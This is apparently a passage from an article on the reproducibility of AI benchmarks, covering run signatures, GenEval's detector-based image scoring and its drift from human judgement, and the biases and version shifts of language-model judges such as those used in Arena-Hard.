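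*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied across several graphics processors and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and considerable for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Different models varied by similar amounts, so the paper concludes that gaps between their benchmark scores more likely reflect real differences in their probabilities or in the length of their replies. This is reassuring for large gaps, but for a gap of a point or two, the simplest safeguard is to run the test several times and report the spread.

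### A signature for a benchmark run

SacreBLEU's signature is short because the program starts from finished translations. A signature for a language model benchmark would also have to cover how the model produced its answers.

| Part of the run | What the signature would record |
|---|---|
| Questions | Benchmark version, and a hash of the questions and correct answers |
| Prompt and marking | Harness and version, prompt template, number and order of solved examples, marking rule |
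| Model | Dated name or exact checkpoint, and the name that the server returned |
| Where it ran | Service, or inference engine with version and numerical precision; dates of the run |
| Generation | Temperature, seed, reasoning setting, output limit, stopping rule, number of runs |
| Agent, if any | Scaffold and version, tools, network access, limits on steps, tokens and time, memory and processors |

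If another model marks the answers, the signature should also include that model's name and prompt. An invented signature for a simple test without an agent might read `mmlu#3f9a1c|lm-eval:0.4.8|shots:5|mark:text|gpt-4o-2024-11-20|openai|2025-03-04|temp:0|max:20|runs:3`. The hash after the benchmark's name would have revealed the Entity-Matching problem, which the recipe, seed and question numbers did not. Like CoTK's codes, the hash would show only that the questions differed, so authors would also have to publish the questions or the software versions that produced them.

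Some papers already report much of this information. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests ten models in seven scaffolds on 300 tasks, lists each scaffold's version, the temperature, the context window size and the 150-turn limit. It ran each combination only once because of the cost, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs.

Harnesses could fill in most of the fields automatically, and Inspect's logs contain many of them. For hosted models, only the company knows which hardware processed a request or whether it switched to a compressed copy of the model, so the date is a rough substitute.

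## Benchmarks scored by another model: object detectors and AI judges

A harness can mark a multiple-choice question by comparing answer letters, but it can't check a picture of three red cups or a letter of complaint that way, because many different outputs would be correct. Benchmarks for such tasks use a second model to score the outputs, just as COMET scores translations. Most of these scoring models were built for other purposes, and the systems they score keep changing, so a scorer that was accurate at first can become inaccurate even if it stays the same.

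### How GenEval checks a picture

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether image generators follow simple instructions. Its 553 short prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, a given number of objects, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects in different colours.

An object detector, a network that finds and labels the things in a picture, does most of the checking. GenEval uses Mask2Former, which learned from COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 kinds of labelled everyday objects. For each object it finds, Mask2Former returns a box, an outline, a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software then applies some rules:

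- Every requested object must appear with a confidence above 0.3.
- For counting, the number of detections must equal the number in the prompt. The threshold rises to 0.9 here, because the detector tends to return too many low-confidence boxes when a picture contains several objects of one kind.
- For positions, the software compares the centres of the two boxes, which must be a minimum distance apart.
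- For colours, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to pick the closest colour name.

An image scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average of the pass rates on the six tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues tested GenEval's verdicts on 1,200 images, each judged by five people. GenEval agreed with the people 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement among the people themselves. Known sources of error included objects with holes, which caused mistakes in the colour check, and clip art, which looks unlike the detector's training photographs.

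### Drift from human judgement

The detector and CLIP are both downloadable, so GenEval scores are reproducible and comparable between groups that use the same code and prompts. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested in *GenEval 2* whether the scores were still valid. They generated an image for every prompt with eight models released from 2022 to 2025. For the six models trained to use longer descriptions, they also generated images from expanded prompts. Three people judged whether each image matched its original prompt, giving 23,226 judgements in total, and the majority decided.

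The table shows the percentage of correct images without expanded prompts, in rough order of release.

| Image generator | GenEval score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
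| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

Many papers claim improvements of 2 or 3 points on GenEval, far less than the recent gaps between GenEval scores and human judgments. The gaps also differ between models, which changes the ranking. People rank Gemini first, but it is third on GenEval. Lenient annotators can't explain why the gaps have grown, since they were slightly stricter than the detector on the oldest model.

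Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to changes in the images. COCO usually shows dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table, the detector labelled it a bench, so the image failed.

The drift also hid that the benchmark had become too easy. With expanded prompts, people judged 94.8% to 96.7% of the images from the four most capable models correct, while these models scored between 79.6 and 87.2 on GenEval. The models therefore seemed to have room for improvement, and some later gains in score may have come from producing images that the detector handles better.

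*EPIC* (2026), a paper on controlling image generators, gives similar evidence. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the paper's images that GenEval had marked incorrect and judged 190 of them correct. The audit skipped the images that GenEval had passed, so it can't show how many of those were wrong, and it relies on another model's judgment.

GenEval scores also vary by chance. Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues (2026), in *ORCA*, estimated by how much. They generated four images per prompt, or 2,212 in total, then resampled the pass-or-fail results 1,000 times. For a pass rate p on n images, the standard deviation should be about

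√(p × (1 − p) / n)

which is 0.0097 for their best model, whose score was 0.291. Resampling gave 0.010. The best earlier training method in their comparison, REPA, scored 0.275 with a standard deviation of 0.009. The lead of 0.016 is only about 1.2 times the combined standard deviation of 0.013, so it could be chance, although their model had half as much training. The lead over ordinary training (0.247) is much safer. These error bars don't cover the detector's mistakes or the effect of retraining, since Hemmat and colleagues trained each configuration once.

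### The successor and its own scorer

GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten parts, such as an object, a colour or a relation. Qwen3-VL, a downloadable model that answers questions about pictures, answers one question about each part. To estimate whether the whole image is right, Kamath and colleagues score it with the geometric mean of the probabilities that Qwen3-VL gives to the right answers. BLEU also uses a geometric mean. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.63.

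This scorer ranks the eight models almost as people do, with only FLUX.1-dev out of place. But it gives Gemini a score of 44.6, while people judged 31.0% of the images fully correct, so the score doesn't measure the percentage of correct images. Scores also vary between samples. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports that with one image per prompt, the standard error is 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another, and that using four images per prompt halves both errors.

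Qwen3-VL will also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen as the scorer, using a simpler method that asks one question about the whole prompt. Each generation agreed well with human judgments on image models older than itself and less well on newer ones. Asking a separate question about each part of the prompt reduced this effect, but they expect that larger changes in the images could still cause drift.

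### What goes into a judge model's verdict

For text, the scorer is usually a judge model, a general-purpose language model that grades other models' answers. Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, has 500 difficult requests. The judge receives a request with two answers, one from the tested model and one from a fixed baseline model, and returns one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Two Arena-Hard scores may come from different judges. In the version that *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) examined, the documentation named Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, but the code used GPT-4.1 by default.

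The order of the answers affects an AI judge's verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed pairs of answers to 21 judges in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate differed from half by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B's by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts every time it saw the same input, so rerunning it on the same inputs would not have revealed the bias. Arena-Hard avoids most of this problem by judging each pair in both orders.

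The consistency of AI judges also depends on sampling temperature. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

An AI judge's verdicts on borderline cases vary a lot even at temperature 0. Yorke kept two models' answers to the Arena-Hard requests fixed and had one dated version of GPT-4.1 judge them repeatedly on the same day. Three runs with identical settings gave GPT-4.1 mini, the tested model, scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Yorke then changed the judge's instructions. The table shows how the average score changed and the share of requests whose outcome (win, loss or tie) differed from the default.

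| Change to the judge's instructions | Change in score | Requests with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None, same instructions run again | about 1 point | 21.2% |
| Added a description of the task as coding help | +0.5 | 23.3% |
| Told the judge to put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% |
| Asked for a verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% |

The average is much steadier than the single verdicts because the changes mostly cancel out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 moved away. One point can still matter on a crowded leaderboard. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring method, the three identical runs ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. The last row reflects more than the missing reasoning, because Yorke's shorter instructions also left out the request to look for errors.

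Other studies also found that wording matters, though not equally for all judges. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges the same 880 items under two instructions with the same meaning. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for each judge's inconsistency with itself. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the average accuracy of the strongest judges varied by less than a point across three prompts, but for a single judge on one criterion in one language, the best and worst prompts differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points on average.

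### When only the judge changes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five judges on 4,000 pairs of answers from nine models. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the models matched the ranking from users' votes (1 means the same order and 0 no relation), and how often the judge gave the same verdict when the two answers were swapped.

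| Judge | Match with human ranking | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 87.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 78.5% |

The more capable judges did not agree more closely with the voters. They may give more weight to correctness than casual users do, so this doesn't make them worse judges. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim couldn't tell whether this caused its poor result. Any of the five judges would have been a defensible choice for a paper, but they would have produced quite different rankings.

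In other benchmarks, the choice of judge hardly matters. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) regraded nine models' stored answers to cybersecurity questions with a second judge, which agreed with the original on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a planning benchmark, a second judge agreed on 84.0% of single verdicts and ranked the 16 models in nearly the same order (correlation 0.94). *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) averaged 64 verdicts on each solution to a mathematics problem and found that different prompts changed the scores but not the order much. Narrow questions and averaging probably explain most of this stability. A judge has far more freedom when asked which answer is better than when given a list of specific points to check.

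Upgrading a judge model can also change its scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scored the same research proposals with old and new versions of three downloadable models. The new Qwen was more lenient, while the new Gemma was possibly a little stricter. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score as each other, although it wrote a different, sensible justification for each. If a pipeline had selected the top 30% of proposals, the upgrade would have changed 37% of the selection with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. Some of that change is sampling noise, because the judges ran at temperature 0.6.

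Upgrades to a judge model don't move scores in a consistent direction within one family. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, changing from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 shifted scores by 45 points, and changing from 4.5 to 4.6 shifted them by 133 points the other way. The second shift equals two thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no significant gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax models.

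### Freezing or updating the scorer

The best argument for freezing a scorer is that old results are usually available only as copied scores. If the GenEval maintainers replaced the detector, nobody could compare a 2023 score with a new one unless someone had kept the images or could rerun the old model. A frozen scorer's faults are also known and the same for everyone, whereas an upgrade can fail as badly as Mistral's did. Post kept WMT's tokenisation in SacreBLEU for a similar reason.

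These benchmarks differ from SacreBLEU, however, because a frozen detector or judge makes different errors on different generations of systems, while a tokeniser's rules don't become less accurate as translations improve. Using identical software therefore doesn't guarantee that a difference in scores reflects a difference between the systems. GenEval, for example, understated Gemini's lead over Stable Diffusion 2.1 by 20 points. The case for updating the detector or judge is strongest at the top of a leaderboard, where researchers most need an accurate comparison.

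Correcting a frozen scorer with a formula is risky. If a judge accepts a share s of correct outputs and a share f of wrong ones, the true share of correct outputs is

(share accepted − f) / (s − f)

and researchers can estimate s and f from a sample that people have labelled. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this on successive versions of coding agents. Using the old version's s and f to correct the new version's score was worse than no correction in 59 of 60 cases. The typical value of s − f was only 0.19 to 0.38, and dividing by 0.25 turns an error of 2 points into one of 8. But the uncorrected judge reversed the order of two versions no more often than random errors would have.

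Researchers have tried several compromises between freezing and updating.

Kamath and colleagues recommend judges with released weights, since many image benchmarks rely on GPT-4o, which its owner can change or withdraw. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to SacreBLEU for judges. It runs Arena-Hard and three similar benchmarks with any judge and saves the command, settings and software versions. With its standard prompt, the downloadable Gemma 4 31B agreed with human votes as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash did, at about half the price. But JudgeArena's prompt differs from those of the original benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared with their published leaderboards, a problem that also held back clean-fid. Released weights don't prevent drift either, since GenEval drifted even though its detector was downloadable from the start.

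Fixed versions of hosted judges give weaker protection. Yorke used a dated version, and a fifth of the outcomes still changed between runs. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) also checked a fingerprint on every call to its main judge. The server returns this code to identify its set-up, and it can reveal changes that don't show in a dated name. Once a company retires the model, only saved verdicts remain, which is why Han and Kim published all of theirs.

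Rescoring stored outputs does the most to resolve the conflict because it gives old systems new scores as well. It is often cheap, and Han and Kim paid about $157 for about 60,000 judgements. Rescoring is only possible if developers have published their outputs, which for GenEval would mean only 2,212 images per model.

When a new scorer replaces an old one, reporting both scores helps readers who have only the old numbers. *EPIC* uses GenEval 2 as its main evaluation but also reports the original GenEval score. Having both scores doesn't give readers a reliable way to convert one into the other, though. Zhang and Yang found that the best single rule for converting old judge scores into new ones removed less than 8% of the item-by-item differences. Two scorers can also agree on a wrong result. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22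 of 23 comparisons between models, and both got the same one wrong.

A small set of human labels is therefore a better check than another judge. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 test calls on items of known quality before any upgrade. They advise against using a new judge that gives nearly everything the same score. If the new judge changes the order of the items, they recommend rescoring the old outputs, and if it only shifts the average, they consider an adjustment enough. They set the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the thresholds gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of hosted judges.

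Benchmark maintainers who have the old outputs can update the scorer under a new version name, rescore everything and check a sample against human judgments. If the outputs are gone, the old scores can be compared only with other scores from the old scorer. Even that comparison can be misleading, as it is for recent image models on GenEval.
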